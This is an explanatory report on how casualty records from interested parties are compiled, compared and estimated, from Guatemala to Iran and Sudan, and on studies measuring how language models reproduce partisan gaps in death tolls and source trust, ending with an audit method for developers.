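# How AI systems should weigh disputed facts from interested parties: methods from conflict casualty records

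## Who keeps casualty records and why they disagree

Casualty recording is the systematic collection and checking of information about people who die in wars and political violence. Governments, armed groups, United Nations missions, churches, victims' associations and newspapers all keep such records. Most of these are interested parties, meaning that they gain or lose by what others believe about the deaths they report. For about twenty-five years, statisticians have compared and matched these records and estimated the deaths that none of them recorded. Designers of AI systems now face a similar problem, because a system that answers questions about a war has to draw on what the parties and their supporters have written. The designers must decide what the system should treat as true when nearly everyone who supplies the facts has a side.

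In public debate, people mostly judge a new casualty figure by the politics of whoever issued it and pay little attention to how the data were collected, Giger notes in *Casualty recording in armed conflict*. This is a poor way to judge figures, if only because a partisan source may hold the only records. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, at one point stopped trying to produce figures for Syria because reliable information was so hard to get, according to its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019). Syrian groups, meanwhile, compiled lists victim by victim.

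### The kinds of record

A named list has one entry for each dead person. *Unique Entity Estimation with Application to the Syrian Conflict* (2017) describes four such lists for Syria. Three came from groups with trusted networks on the ground, which got some of their information from religious leaders, hospitals and morgues. The fourth came from a website that gathered records from other organisations and the media. Lists that look alike can be compiled in quite different ways. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) recounts that during El Salvador's civil war Tutela Legal, a project of the Catholic archdiocese, investigated every denunciation before publishing it, while the Salvadoran Human Rights Commission took down more than 9,000 testimonies. Some records also lack names. *Before Justice, a country has to count its dead* (Magno, 2026) previewed the Philippine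 truth commission's first report on the "drug war", which documents 8,320 dead, 499 of them without names.

An event report lists each incident with its place, date and number of dead. Nigeria Watch builds its record from ten national daily newspapers. Airwars, which covers the air war in Iraq and Syria, works from military briefings, other organisations' records, the English and Arabic press, and contacts in Iraq. Event reports are quick to produce and depend heavily on rules about what counts as an event.

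Organisations that record casualties can reach very different totals without being partisan or careless, because they use different counting rules. For Sudan in 2025, the monitoring organisation ACLED reported around 19,000 deaths from political violence, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) reported more than 70,000. Paola Vesco and her team explain the gap in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). ACLED counts only deaths that it can tie to a specific incident, and it takes the most conservative figure where sources conflict. UCDP also accepts totals for a longer period or a wider area, which it enters as "summary" events. One such total, from a research laboratory at Yale, was at least 60,000 dead during and after the capture of the city of El-Fasher. That estimate alone is larger than the difference between the two datasets.

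In household surveys, interviewers visit a random sample of homes, ask who in each household has died, and use the answers to estimate deaths across the population. The margin of error can be large. Forensic teams such as the Guatemala Forensic Anthropology Foundation exhume mass graves and identify the remains. They usually have to wait until the fighting is over, and they need the state's permission, so a government with something to hide can stop the work.

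A claimed total is a number with no individual records behind it. On 21 January 2026 the Iranian government announced that 3,117 people had died in the protests that began on 28 December. (Records of deaths in protests and crackdowns take the same forms as records of war deaths.) The figure was a claimed total until eleven days later, when the president's office published 2,986 names and said it had yet to identify the other 131 people. The government's opponents published claimed totals too. *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026), a statement by the Oslo-based group Iran Human Rights, put the killings the group had documented at 3,428 but suggested that the true number might be around 25,000. The group said that the authorities had announced, on average, only 12 per cent of the executions it recorded over five years, and supposed that the same fraction might hold for the protests. The larger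 number has no individual records behind it, and how a state announces executions may be a bad guide to how it counts people shot in the street.

### What a single record asserts

A record of one death can contain five facts: whether the person died, when and where, the cause, whether they were a civilian or a fighter, and who killed them. These facts come from different evidence, so one can be wrong or missing when the others are not. OHCHR asks its recorders for a minimum that includes place, date, cause, the alleged perpetrator and, where the laws of war apply, the victim's status. It treats the name as desirable, but expects recorders to make every effort to find it. It also accepts that recorders may never establish some of these facts. After a suicide bombing in a city, investigators may not learn who each victim was, or whether a man was shopping or taking part in the fighting. Where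 several armed groups operate, they may not learn which one was responsible.

Recorders fill some of these gaps with presumptions. OHCHR gives the example of a system that counts the victims of a market bombing as civilians unless it has information to the contrary. A recorder with a stricter presumption would report fewer civilian victims of the same bombing. The scope of a recorder's count matters as much. The UN mission in Libya left people executed after capture out of its January 2019 figures because it counted only direct casualties of hostilities. A local group that included them would have had a higher total, and both totals could have been correct.

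Two sources can agree on part of a record and dispute the rest, as they did over one death from the Iranian protests. Amir-Hesam Khodayari-Fard, aged 22, died in the city of Kuhdasht on 31 December 2025. The Revolutionary Guard described him as a member of the Basij, its volunteer militia. KHRN's *At least 150 Kurdish citizens killed in Iran protest crackdown* (2026) reports that his father rejected this at the funeral and said that security forces had killed him. KHRN is a Kurdish rights group and is itself an interested party. The government's list of names doesn't settle such disputes because it gives only a full name, the father's first name and six digits of an identity number, as Motamedi reported for Al Jazeera.

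| Question | The government's list of 2,986 names | The death of Khodayari-Fard |
|---|---|---|
| Did this person die? | Yes | Yes; both sides agree |
| When and where? | Blank | 31 December 2025, Kuhdasht |
| From what cause? | Blank | Gunshot, according to KHRN |
| Civilian or fighter? | Blank | Basij member, according to the Guard; his father denied it |
| At whose hands? | Blank | Security forces, according to his father and KHRN |

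Both sides can use a list this bare. State-aligned newspapers put the names on their front pages as proof of transparency, while the director of Iran Human Rights called the number of names an admission of a "vast massacre", as RFE/RL reported. Officials blamed most of the killing on "terrorist" agents and on American and Israeli interference. Amnesty International, using verified videos and witness accounts, reported that security forces had fired on protesters from streets and rooftops. So the parties agree that thousands died but disagree about who killed them. The list is good evidence that the people on it are dead, since a government accused of the killings has little reason to inflate the toll, but it is not evidence of who shot them. A system that gave the government a single reliability score would therefore misjudge either its list or its account of who was responsible.

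### Deaths left out, invented or blamed on the wrong party

Coverage bias is the tendency of a source to record some kinds of victim more often than others, even when every record is true. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019), in *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond*, name trust and logistics as the two main influences on whether a death is recorded. Survivors talk to people they trust, and interviewers record what happened in places they can reach. In Guatemala, Catholic communities that trusted the Church's researchers were less likely to report to a coalition of organisations associated with the left, and the coalition's witnesses were less likely to report to the Church. In Peru, non-governmental organisations tended to record victims of the armed forces and to miss victims of the Shining Path, the Maoist insurgents. A source's purpose also affects what it records.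 *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) contrasts advocates who collect cases to hold perpetrators to account with truth commissions that may want to preserve a memory.

States leave out deaths too, sometimes those of their own personnel. *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* (Turse, 2026) reports that the US military acknowledged Major Sorffly Davius's March 2026 death during the Iran war only after six months and repeated questions from a news site. The case shows that an institution with every means of knowing about a death can still leave it off the count, although one late entry does not establish a bias.

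Fabrication is the inclusion of deaths that did not happen. Unlike omission, it is proved by showing that a person on the list is alive or never existed. People often make this charge about deaths that were real. In Bangladesh, critics allege that the official list of those killed in the protests of July 2024 contains hundreds of deaths unrelated to the movement, as IANS's *Investigation claims hundreds of unrelated deaths included in Bangladesh's 'July Martyr' list* (2026) reports. If they are right, the list misstates why those people died and overstates the toll of the protests, but the deaths still happened. Attribution, the statement of who caused a death, can also be wrong when the death is real.

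Separating these errors lets us work out what would have to be true for a disputed figure to be correct. Radio Farda's *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه* (2026) reported that Iran Human Rights published a list of more than 4,200 dead in September 2026, which the group called a minimum. For the official total of 3,117 to be complete, more than a thousand entries on that list would have to be duplicates, deaths outside the government's definition, or fabrications. Somebody could check this name by name. The group also found 47 people whom local governorates or state media had named as dead but whom the president's list omits. These omissions count against the official total but don't disprove it, because the 47 could be among the 131 dead whom officials said they had not yet identified.

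A source's interests do not explain every gap, either. HRANA, a rights group in Washington, had already published 7,007 names in February, with dates and cities, according to Ava Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026). The counts from two organisations critical of the same government therefore differ by about 2,800 people. Different verification standards or networks of informants might explain the difference, but the totals alone are not enough to tell.

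### Why pooling the lists gives only a minimum

The obvious way to use several incomplete lists is to merge them and remove the duplicates. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes (2012) explain in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts* that the result is a lower bound on the number of dead, provided that the duplicates have been removed successfully. The entries must also be true and refer to the same set of events. If one man is counted twice because his name is spelled two ways, or if some entries are fabricated, the total can exceed the true number of dead.

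Even after records from several sources are combined and duplicates removed, they can miss most killings. In Guatemala, three sources together documented more than 54,000 different killings, but a statistical estimate put the total at more than 132,000. By that estimate, about six in ten of those killed appeared in none of the three sources.

The shortfall matters more because the pool is not a fair sample of the dead. Suppose, in an invented war, that the army and the insurgents each kill 1,000 people. Two organisations work independently, and because of whom they know, each records 60 per cent of the army's victims and 10 per cent of the insurgents'. Each list therefore contains 600 of the army's victims and 100 of the insurgents', so the army appears responsible for 86 per cent of the killing. The pooled list misses a victim only when both organisations do, which has a probability of 0.4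 × 0.4 for the army's victims and 0.9 × 0.9 for the insurgents'. It therefore contains 840 of the army's victims and 190 of the insurgents', which puts the army's share at 82 per cent when the true share is 50 per cent. Adding a third independent organisation with the same coverage would lower the figure only to 78 per cent.

Someone who saw only the pool of 1,030 names could not detect its bias, and agreement among the lists would even look like confirmation. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle therefore call a pooled list a non-representative sample with unknown biases. Telling a person or a machine to "combine all the sources" is not enough to correct for those biases.

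### How the records reach a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Casualty records reach it at three points.

The first is training, in which the developer adjusts the model until its predictions fit the training text, and text that is repeated more often has more influence. Thousands of articles may repeat a total such as 3,117 because it fits into a headline, while a list of 2,986 names may appear only once, in a file that few pages copy. The model then learns mostly the claimed total, often without its provenance, the record of where the figure came from and how it was passed on. Careful recorders do keep that information. In *What data should casualty recorders collect?*, Every Casualty asks them to note the kind of source and the specific document behind each record, but for internal use, so the public text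 may never include these details.

Models also get records through retrieval, in which a search finds documents and the model uses them to write its answer. A question about the Iranian dead could bring up figures of 3,117, 3,428, more than 4,200 or 7,007. The second and third figures come from the same organisation, eight months apart, and are compatible, but a system that ignored the dates would conclude that the organisation had contradicted itself.

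Finally, developers score models against labelled data, which pairs questions with answers that someone has marked as correct. Whoever writes the answer key has to choose a source. If the question is how many people political violence killed in Sudan in 2025, an answer of 70,000 is wrong under a key taken from ACLED, and 19,000 is wrong under one taken from UCDP. Developers also use such labels for further training, so the choice of dataset affects what the model learns. Some lists are already in a form that suits all these uses. Tech for Palestine's *Killed in Gaza*, for instance, republishes names issued by health officials in Gaza as machine-readable files.

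The next section reports measurements of how models now treat partisan sources, including evidence that they reproduce partisan gaps. The report then explains the statisticians' procedure in order, with Peru and Kosovo as the cases. The steps are finding out what each source could see and wanted to show, matching records and detecting copies, estimating the deaths on no list by multiple systems estimation (MSE), and testing the estimate. The report then covers two situations that the standard procedure does not fit, a list kept by one side, as in Gaza, and claimed totals with no names behind them. The remaining sections apply the methods to training data and to writing and scoring answers, then discuss what casualty statistics can and cannot do for AI.

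## Measure how a model treats partisan sources now

A developer who wants a language model to handle disputed death tolls better should first measure how it handles them now, because the remedy depends on the fault. Some models repeat one side's account because they were trained mostly on that side's text. Others are given good documents but weigh them badly, so more documents will not help much. Researchers have tested for both problems, but mostly on politics or general knowledge rather than war deaths, and many of the tests used models that are now several generations old.

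### What a model learns from state media

Outsiders cannot see the training data of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, inferred the influence of Chinese state media from six separate studies. They started with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. The first held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

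The team looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public dataset of web pages for training models. They counted a page as a match when it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article to suggest copying. About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language pages and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of this text in the training data.

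The team tested whether commercial models had trained on such text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model is unlikely to do that with a phrase absent from its training data, so these models had probably trained on the state's text. The test doesn't measure how the text affected their answers.

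Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and ordinary web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. The other two kinds of text moved the answers in the same direction, but less. The original model had answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

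This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text, so the causal claim depends on it. It shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers more than other Chinese text does. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude, because the state's articles came last in training, and later text tends to influence a model more. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

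The researchers could change only the questions they put to commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that raters could not tell which language had been used. Nine research assistants picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. Questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT and Chinese question-and-answer sites produced a similar gap in several models. The language of the question caused the difference, since the researchers changed nothing else. The explanation that state media caused it is an inference, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government for other reasons.

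The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its national language. In such a country, one government's media policy can affect a large part of what is written in that language. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable to those in power than the English answer. This result is correlational, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. The pattern did not appear when the team used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so these languages do not simply produce more favourable answers about every country.

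The models in the published paper are now "essentially retired", according to the team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026). The team reran the analyses on newer models and reports that the findings held. The project's *Cross-National Audit* page includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The new percentages are not strictly comparable with the older ones, because the team used different models as judges and dropped every question that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent.

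Waight and colleagues think this effect on AI has so far been unintentional. A government that controls its press during a war fills the text published in its language with its own account and keeps other accounts out. A model later trained on that text learns mostly the government's account.

### Death counts in the languages of both sides

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) tested whether the language of a question changes the death toll the model reports. They chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from the event data of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). For each strike, they gave GPT-3.5 the date and place and asked how many people had died. Because the model's answers varied between attempts, they asked 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of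 the people attacked.

The death tolls were 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, plus or minus 11 points, and 33 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, plus or minus 12. Steinert and Kazenwadel divided each gap by the average of the two answers, so a 34 per cent gap means something like 83 dead in Hebrew and 117 in Arabic. The amount of text in each language can't explain both gaps, because Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, while Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

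These averages leave out answers in which the model denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Such answers were much more common in the attackers' languages, with 50 in Hebrew against 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish against none in Kurdish. Counting them as zero deaths raises the average gap above 50 per cent. Some of these answers were worse than no answer. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurds, the model often described how the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, killed 13 Turks in a cave in 2021.

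Steinert and Kazenwadel checked GPT-3.5's death tolls against Arabic news reports from the days after each Israeli strike. For the strikes they could trace, the tolls in the Arabic press agreed with UCDP's, and GPT-3.5 gave higher figures in both Hebrew and Arabic. This suggests that even the lower Hebrew figures were too high. The researchers think the model failed to match tolls to the right strikes and instead used numbers from more famous attacks, or running totals for a whole war. Famous attacks tend to be deadly, so these mistakes would raise the figures, especially in the language that had covered those attacks most. UCDP also relies largely on news reports, so it may share the press's errors, which makes the agreement between the two weaker evidence that the tolls are right.

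They found a different problem in the Turkish press. For 50 Turkish strikes, they could find only one Turkish report with a death toll, and it listed one death where UCDP had five. The model therefore had almost nothing to learn from in the Turkish press. Giving the model the record of the particular strike when it answers might fix both problems, but a search in Turkish alone would not find that record.

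GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so these percentages should not be used as estimates for a current model. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict and found gaps in the same direction, though GPT-4 gave fewer evasive answers and fewer exact figures.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested models' opinions instead of the numbers they gave. In September 2026, Chupilkin gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Ten statements supported Russia's side and ten supported Ukraine's. He subtracted the models' average agreement with the Ukrainian statements from their average agreement with the Russian ones to get a score between −100 and 100. The score favoured Ukraine in every language, but less strongly in Russian (−45) than in Ukrainian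 (−70).

Chupilkin also matched the scores to countries by official language. Countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers tended to view Russia more favourably in opinion polls (a correlation of 0.57) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71). He suggests that propaganda in many languages may have entered the training text, but he did not trace any. Part of the pattern may instead come from poor comprehension. Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, leaned least towards Ukraine and has little written text online. A model that understands a statement poorly may give it a middling score, which would look like a shift towards Russia. Poor comprehension is a less likely explanation for Russian, which the models handle fluently. The gap between Russian and Ukrainian is therefore stronger evidence, and it shows that language still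 affects how models from 2026 treat a war. It doesn't show whether death tolls still differ by a third, but a developer can check that by repeating Steinert and Kazenwadel's procedure.

### What the search engine brings back

Retrieval should make a model depend less on what it learned in training, but someone also has to choose and pay for the documents it finds. Many Western newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' web crawlers, while state media are usually free. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that chatbots with search often send users to state media for this reason. This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith, because the search engine can return only what it can open.

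Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* (2026) audited how AI models answer questions about Iran, and separated the effect of the search engine from that of the model. Researchers working with the Persian fact-checking group Factnameh asked seven models 48 questions, most of them in Persian, on topics including the 2022 protests and the nuclear programme. Five models first answered using their own search, and then all seven answered using the same search engine, Exa. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each answer as siding with the state (1), balanced (2) or challenging the state (3).

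The models' average scores ranged from 2.42 to 2.50 when they all used the same search engine, and from 2.42 to 2.61 when they used their own. Much of the apparent political difference between the models therefore came from differences in their search results. The researchers learned this from a mistake in an earlier version of the audit. The testing platform had switched some models to Exa without telling the researchers, who then described the results as those models' own habits.

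About a third of the sources the models cited through Exa were outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian, Radio Farda and Voice of America's Persian service. Sources linked to the Iranian state, including its licensed press, made up less than 16 per cent. Gazzetta grants that much of the foreign-funded journalism is serious. But the United States fought a war with Iran in 2026, which makes the outlets it funds interested parties, however good their reporting. An answer that cites five such outlets may appear to have five independent sources.

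The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers asked about the same topics in the state's vocabulary and in the opposition's. When the models used their own search, the average score moved by between 0.67 and 1.08 points, several times the difference between any two models. With Exa, it moved by as much as 1.5 points for three of the models. The researchers' explanation is that a question in the state's vocabulary retrieves pages that also use it, and the model follows those pages. Someone who asks how many "rioters" died and someone who asks how many "martyrs" died may therefore get documents from opposite sides.

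Models sometimes answer without searching. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a search on only 21 per cent of the Persian questions, compared with 54 per cent of the same questions in English. It answered the remaining Persian questions from its training alone, which state media can influence.

### Which of two documents a model follows

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the named source affects which value a model chooses when documents disagree. They used invented people, buildings and events so that the models could not answer from memory. For each one, they made two tables that differed in a single detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and asked the model which value was right. They ran 7,440 pairs, each in both orders, through 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo,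 Llama and Gemma families.

Their measure is the change in the model's choice when the names appear:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the value in table A. Suppose a model chooses A 50 per cent of the time when neither table has a source, and 70 per cent of the time when A comes from a ministry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the ministry over the user is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the rate without sources removes any tendency to choose A because of the value itself.

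The models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Adding the option "Can't be answered" made little difference, and most models still picked a side in most cases, though nothing in the tables could show which side was right.

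Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against two matching tables from social media. Every model now preferred the social media version. The preference shifted toward social media by 34 points on average when the two tables came from different users, and by 30 points when the same user's table appeared twice. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government table. Repeating the text therefore accounted for almost all of the effect, and having a second person vouch for it added very little.

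For casualty figures, this is nearly the opposite of what we want. If fifty websites copy a claimed total from one press release, it is still one claim, but it would fill a model's search results. Two investigators who separately confirmed a toll might be mentioned in only one sentence of one report, and the model would give their agreement little weight.

Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped somewhat, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the model's original preferences between sources. They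 do not know whether it would work on realistic documents. The method preserves whatever ranking the model started with, so it would also preserve a preference for governments.

### Why trusting governments is a fault in wartime

The preference was reasonable in these experiments because the invented agencies had names like "Civil Registry" and the questions were about things like birth dates, which a civil registry records and has little reason to falsify. But a model that responds to the type of institution would give the same advantage to the defence ministry of a government at war, which has strong reason to misstate how many civilians its army has killed.

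The bottom of the ranking does as much harm as the top. When a state is accused of killing its own citizens, the evidence against it often comes first from relatives, local activists and videos on social media, the sources the models ranked last. In the dispute over Amir-Hesam Khodayari-Fard's death, a model that decided by type of source would believe the Revolutionary Guard over his father. Asking several models would not expose the mistake, because nearly all the models tested ranked sources the same way.

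Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they note that interest groups can capture institutions and that individuals from marginalised groups can be more credible than the official view. Ranking individuals above institutions would be no better for casualty records, because a model would then dismiss the Iranian government's own list of the dead. The model needs to assess what a source would gain from the particular statement, which a ranking of source types can't show.

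### Whether models can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify which news outlets have a good record. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who held some belief in 1973. Then they told it that a certain news site gave a different number and asked the question again. The site's number was either the true value or that value multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. The 132 news sites were real, and each had a reliability score that combined several sets of published ratings.

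Source discernment is the degree to which a model changes its answer more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure it as the rank correlation between the size of the change and the reliability of the source. The correlation is 1 if more reliable sources always produce larger changes, and 0 if reliability makes no difference.

Over about 670,000 trials, the 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06 on source discernment. Given the same claim from two sites, they changed their answer more for the more reliable site in 51 or 52 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. Popularity mattered about twice as much as reliability, but both correlations were very small (0.07 and 0.03). Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth. GPT-5 was the best at this and kept 92 per cent of its correct answers when shown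 a false claim, but its source discernment was 0.03, no better than average.

The scores make the models look somewhat worse than they are. When a model can already answer correctly without the sources, it is right to ignore them all, good or bad, but each such case pulls the correlation towards zero. This can't fully explain the low scores, because when the models changed wrong answers, they made them worse slightly more often than better.

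Part of the problem is that models don't fully use the information they have about sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering again, the ratings agreed moderately well with the published ones (a correlation of 0.41). Rating the sites first raised source discernment to 0.09. Discernment was 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings, so their answers still only partly reflected those ratings. Any developer can make this improvement by adding an instruction to rate sources first.

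Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found the same gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement. They gave models an invented fact in a piece of fan fiction or an anonymous rant, and told them to answer "I don't know" unless they had a trustworthy source. Most models repeated the fact almost every time, and even the best did so in more than 35 per cent of cases. They did much better when a reputable document contradicted the bad one, and models that reasoned step by step before answering did best. A bad source is therefore more dangerous when no other source contradicts it, and early in a war one party's claimed total is often the only number available.

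Both groups tested models from 2025 or earlier. Slightly newer models can use evidence about a source if they are given it. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5, a log of river forecasts by two villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10. On new forecasts, every model gave the better forecaster's claims more credence, by 15 to 41 points out of 100. Five of the six also gave somewhat more credence to his explanations of other natural events, but hardly any more to his claims about spirits.

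Guan's result suggests that showing a model a source's track record would be more useful than hoping it remembers the outlet's reputation. A system could show how the source's earlier death tolls compared with what investigators later established, and it would need a separate record for each kind of fact. Learn2Discern gives each site a single reliability score, so a model with perfect source discernment by that measure could still believe the wrong party about who fired a missile. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source can be credible on one subject and not on another, but they found no ratings that detailed at the scale they needed.

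### An audit for casualty questions

A developer can find out which of these faults a model has by varying one thing at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

| Change only this | If the answer changes, suspect |
|---|---|
| The language of the question, with search off | One side's account in the training text, or confusion between events |
| The search engine | The documents that the engine finds |
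| The vocabulary of the question | A search, or a model, that adopts the asker's side |
| The source named on a document | A preference for a type of institution |
| The number of copies of a document | A habit of treating repetition as support |

The questions should include some events whose death tolls investigators have since established. Otherwise auditors can see that two answers differ but not which is wrong, or whether both are, as when GPT-3.5's answers about Israeli airstrikes were too high in both languages. Auditors should count denials and answers about the wrong event separately, because an average of the remaining numbers hides them. When testing the effect of source names, they should ask who was responsible as well as how many died.

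Each question also has to be asked several times. When Gazzetta's researchers repeated their questions under identical conditions, the score changed for between 4 and 21 per cent of them, depending on the model and the search engine. The whole audit of 1,152 answers took about three hours of machine time and cost a few hundred dollars at most, so it is cheap enough to repeat whenever the model or its search engine changes.

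## Work out what each source could see and wanted to show

A model needs better reasons to trust a source than that it is a ministry or that fifty websites repeat it. Human rights statisticians find such reasons by describing each source before they use its figures. The description explains how the source came to have some records and why it lacks others, and is not meant as an accusation. Price and Ball, in *The Limits of Observation for Understanding Mass Violence*, use "bias" only for a gap between what a source observed and the complete picture.

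A useful description answers five questions:

1. Whom could the source reach?
2. Which of those people trusted it enough to talk?
3. What did it set out to record?
4. What would it gain or lose by leaving deaths out, by inventing them, or by blaming the wrong party?
5. Can anyone else check its records?

### Three projects in Guatemala

Guatemala's government fought left-wing guerrillas from 1960 to 1996, and in the early 1980s its army destroyed whole Maya villages in the western highlands. CHANCE's *The Statistics of Genocide* describes three projects that interviewed survivors in the 1990s. The Catholic Church ran REMHI through 10 of the country's 11 dioceses. A coalition of human rights groups pooled its records at CIIDH, a research centre that also sent out its own interviewers. The CEH, the truth commission created by the peace process, collected more than 11,000 interviews.

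The commission listed 24,910 killings, the Church 21,200 and the coalition 8,533. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues describe the total of 54,643 as unique killings, but it still includes duplicates. Ball (2000), in *The Guatemalan Commission for Historical Clarification*, put the number of different killings on the lists at about 47,800. He estimated that there were 132,000 killings from 1978 to 1996, with a likely range of 119,300 to 145,000. Removing the duplicates raises the share of these killings that are on no list from about six in ten to nearly two thirds. The commission's better-known figure of 200,000 covers the whole war and includes people who disappeared. Guatemalans still dispute whether there was genocide and how many people were killed, and researchers are now making a new estimate with more sources, according to *Lethal during the internal armed conflict in Guatemala (1960–1996)*.

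Each list reflects where its interviewers could go. In San Martín Jilotepeque, a highland district, the commission recorded 1,347 killings, the Church 68 and the coalition 21. Someone who had only the coalition's list might have thought the district almost peaceful. Newspapers missed far more. Ball, Kobrak and Spirer (1999), in *State Violence in Guatemala, 1960-1996*, count seven murders of journalists in July and August 1980, after which the press almost stopped reporting political killings. For 1982, the worst year, they found 31 rural killings in the newspapers and more than 18,000 killings in the coalition's whole database. Censorship was one reason, but city reporters also had few contacts in Maya villages.

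The kind of killing affected what witnesses could see. In the capital, death squads in plain clothes murdered people one at a time, so a witness might know the victim but not who had sent the killers. In the highlands, uniformed soldiers killed people in large groups. Survivors could identify the army but often could not name all the dead. Some soldiers also dressed as guerrillas, so an honest witness could blame the wrong side.

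### Who talked to whom

The coalition began its interviews among people in northern Quiché who had hidden from the army for years and never accepted its rule. Most of its interviewers belonged to opposition organisations. This helps explain why people who testified to the coalition tended to avoid the Church's project, and vice versa. Ball had at first been certain of the opposite, that people who testified to one project would be more likely to testify to another. He reasoned that survivors who found it a relief to testify would look for more chances to do so, and some organisations had encouraged their members to testify to all three projects.

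Ball's figures for the Ixil area, which all three projects covered, allow a rough test. If two projects record victims independently, multiplying the lengths of their lists and dividing by the number of victims who appear on both gives an estimate of the total number killed, so a smaller overlap gives a higher estimate.

| Pair of lists | Estimated killings in the Ixil area |
|---|---|
| Commission and Church | 23,000 |
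| Commission and coalition | 31,900 |
| Church and coalition | 36,500 |

Relative to the size of their lists, the Church and the coalition shared the fewest victims. This is consistent with the account of divided trust, but also with their interviewers having visited different villages. Ball's two reasons could also be true, since they would raise the overlap between every pair of lists. Whatever the cause, the choice of lists changes the estimate by more than half. HRDAG, the group of human rights statisticians that Ball co-founded, advises against estimating from two lists gathered by opposing organisations. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* explains how statisticians can allow for the links between lists when they have three or more.

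### What each project wanted, and who could check it

The coalition states in its report that one of its goals was to establish the state's responsibility for most of the violence. Of the 37,255 killings and disappearances in the report, fewer than 1 per cent are attributed to the guerrillas. Purpose also affects less political sources. In *Views to a Kill*, Davenport and Ball (2002) compared newspapers, human rights documents and interviews on Guatemala, and found that each focused on different kinds of repression, depending partly on the observer's objectives.

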